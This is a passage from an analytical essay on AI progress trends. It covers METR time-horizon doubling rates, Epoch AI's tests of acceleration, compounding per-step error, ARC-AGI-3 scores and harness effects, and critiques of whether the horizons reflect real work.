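| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

The horizon's growth rate depends on the trend's start date. From 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year. From 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024 every 89 days, which is about 17-fold a year. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slightly longer than 89 days, but the tasks are different, so the comparison doesn't show a slowdown.

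The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, compared with 131 on the newer set. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the other 26.

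By May 2026 the enlarged task set was also too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so Kinniment and colleagues needed harder tasks. A rise from one hour to 27 in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026 implies a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is close to their fitted 3.6 months, given that the two measurements used different tasks.

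An independent reanalysis supports the rate of growth more than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed a task raises its estimated difficulty above what METR assumes and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would affect the doubling time too.

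### Other kinds of work

All of these tasks involve software or research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other work from published scores on nine benchmarks. Science questions, competition mathematics and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months.

Horizons for using a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Clumsy tools may be one reason for the gap, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined for OSWorld, one of the tests. If the computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, extrapolation puts it at about an hour by November 2026.

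Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR measured it differently, by how far the car drove between failures. A car has to be right nearly all the time, and testing one costs more than testing a program. Both factors could slow improvement, although one company's system is weak evidence.

METR concluded that a time horizon makes little sense for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but that wouldn't mean this 2024 model could do 16 hours of skilled work. A longer video gives the model more to search, but answering a question about it takes about as many steps. When METR used annotations of which parts of a video mattered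 for each question, the length of those parts had no clear effect on accuracy.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, all its evidence except the driving data came from benchmarks, and researchers tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve. A field where models aren't improving is therefore less likely to have a benchmark.

### Has progress sped up?

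The falling doubling times suggest the horizon is growing faster than exponentially. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April on four measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The report compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line, through a line with one bend and a parabola, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. This test is stricter than choosing the curve that passes closest to the points, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly.

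On three of the four measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. It also could not identify the cause, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and higher spending on each answer all arrived within a few months of one another.

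A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, showing no acceleration. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

Epoch AI warns against generalizing from the other three. They mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning to improve these skills. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

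The vertical axes matter here. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line on its graph is an exponential in hours. It built the mathematics index with a formula from the theory of exams, which gives the probability that a model answers question j correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here bⱼ is the question's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and θ is the model's ability. The score on any one question levels off at 100%, but θ has no maximum, because harder questions can always extend the scale. Altman's claim about intelligence requires an open-ended scale like this one.

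METR's formula has the same form, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. So when the horizon grows exponentially, ability rises at a steady rate. Logarithmic returns to compute would also produce a steady rise, as long as compute keeps growing exponentially.

### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

This match between exponential horizons and logarithmic returns could be an accident of units. There is also a more concrete reason why modest gains in accuracy might lead to much longer tasks. As with the ten-token answers and tangled lines discussed earlier, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length it completes half the time:

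H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H is 69 steps when p is 0.99, 138 when p is 0.995, and 693 when p is 0.999. Over this range, a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points and appear saturated, even though the longest feasible task grew tenfold.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests make progress seem slower than it is. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate. Each doubling therefore requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires a gain of 0.54 percentage points, while going from 512 to 1,024 requires 0.07.

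If accuracy p rose strictly logarithmically with compute, gaining half a percentage point with every tenfold increase, a model at 99% would be perfect after two such increases, and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential horizon fits better with a power law, under which the error rate never reaches zero. If errors fall as C^(−a), where C is compute, the horizon grows as C^a, so it grows exponentially over time when C does.

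The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when answering without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fell below a 50% chance of getting every step right within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models became less accurate over time, partly because the text was getting longer and partly because it contained their own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later accuracy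 fell further. Larger models handled longer text better, but not the planted mistakes.

Models trained to reason didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then gave leading models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% success. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step were equally reliable, GPT-5 would be 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would produce an 18-fold difference in the number of words they could add up.

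The formula describes METR's tasks less well than it describes adding numbers, which is much simpler. Among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third. Random slips would have given it a similar chance on each task, so many failures came from something particular to the task, such as a method the model did not know. Models can also test and repair their programs, so one wrong step is less likely to cause failure. Compounding explains why the horizon can grow much faster than accuracy, but not its exact rate of growth.

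### How much comes from compute and algorithms

Part of the rise comes from growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about fivefold a year. Better algorithms also contribute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that they cut the price of reaching a given score to about a third each year, but this figure measures the cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to training. If the two factors multiply, developers' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

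A horizon that grows tenfold a year would then be proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.85. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would multiply the horizon by about seven, which is 2.8 doublings, so the number of doublings would grow with the logarithm of effective compute.

But step errors must fall far faster than the loss to produce such growth. For the text-and-image models of Shukor and colleagues, the reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.158. If step errors fell at the same rate, 15 times the compute would leave 65% of them, and the horizon would double only every 19 months. METR's trend has been several times faster, even before reasoning models.

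Most errors in predicting text don't stop a model from completing a task, since a model that chooses a different word can still write a working program. Reinforcement learning reduces the errors that do, and longer reasoning lets a model catch some of them. We therefore can't forecast the time horizon from the loss curves in earlier sections, even though both are compatible with power laws.

The algorithmic part may now be speeding up because AI helps with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the result as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts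 for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A graph against time could therefore bend upwards even if the return on each unit of compute stayed the same.

### ARC-AGI-3 in eight months

Some individual scores have risen much faster than the overall trend. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a successor to the puzzles that o3 had solved at great expense. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model must discover the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all the games.

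The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor got a perfect score.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets long. In July, OpenAI had pointed out this difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had completed more than the first level under the standard setup. With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six.

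GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September without the setup, or harness, that Constantin (2026) emphasizes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The best models had scored under 1% on the same test six months earlier, so most of that rise must have come from the model. The harness added 37 points to the model's score, but it contains no hints about the games. With better memory, the model could also use an ability that the standard setup partly hid.

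On the standard setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. By contrast, better scores in the earlier charts for o1 always took more compute.

The benchmark's interface supplies each screen of these games as a grid of numbers that stand for colours, so a language model can process it as text, without an image encoder. High scores are therefore good evidence that models can explore and plan, but not that they have overcome their weak basic perception. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. This approach suits a grid of symbols better than a photograph.

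Smaller systems also improved quickly. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest, whose winning entries are open source and can run offline, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%. The best score on the older ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Three dates are too few to fit a curve, and any score that starts near zero and stops at 100% will look S-shaped. The 100% cap also prevents ARC-AGI-3 from measuring how much further its best models improve.

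### Do the horizons overstate progress?

Some critics reject the word "exponential". *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that an exponential fitted to scores on one test of professional work would have passed 100% within weeks, in April 2026. It argues that S-shaped curves fit percentage scores better. They do, but the 100% limit alone would flatten the scores, so the better fit doesn't show that ability is levelling off.

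The essay raises a more serious objection to the time horizon, which is that once a model is reliable enough to benefit from working longer, its horizon may grow simply because developers let it run longer. On a benchmark of pencil puzzles, GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, while GPT-5.1, which scored lower, cost $0.28. METR normally gives models enough compute for their performance to level off, so a fixed limit doesn't explain the older models' shorter horizons. But newer models can use more compute before they level off, and the resulting gains lengthen their horizons with no adjustment for the added cost.

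The largest dispute is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes them as unrealistic, and METR agrees that they are cleaner than most jobs. The tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

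*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that if the best models had followed METR's trend, their 80% horizon in September would have been 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's real research tasks, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's figure. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

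The 26.7-hour figure was reconstructed from scores on Epoch's capabilities index, and it looks too high. Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours is for 50% success. If the new tasks have the same β as the old ones, the matching 80% horizon is about five and a half hours. The gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would then be about 27-fold, close to the ratio Naam gets from matched models. Impossible requests may account for some of the gap, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of real tasks can't be done at all, a model must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

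At 50% success the gap is smaller. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

The growth at that level was fast, however. In March the same success rate had been 23%. With a β of 0.6, a rise from 23% to 46% is about 1.7 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months. This is close to METR's rate, although the estimate uses METR's β for a different set of tasks. It supports the reply in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the slope of the graph matters more than the exact horizon. The slower growth Naam reports at 80% still suggests that reliability may improve at a different rate, and many employers would want at least 80% before they stopped checking the work.

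Current models also do worse on other tests of real work than their horizons would suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test covers one point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly the models are approaching that standard.

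Tasks that depend on judgement may be furthest behind. METR's November update included some, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because no program can check the answer. If most of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, judgement should improve more slowly than programming. Researchers would need to repeat these tests on several generations of models to find out.
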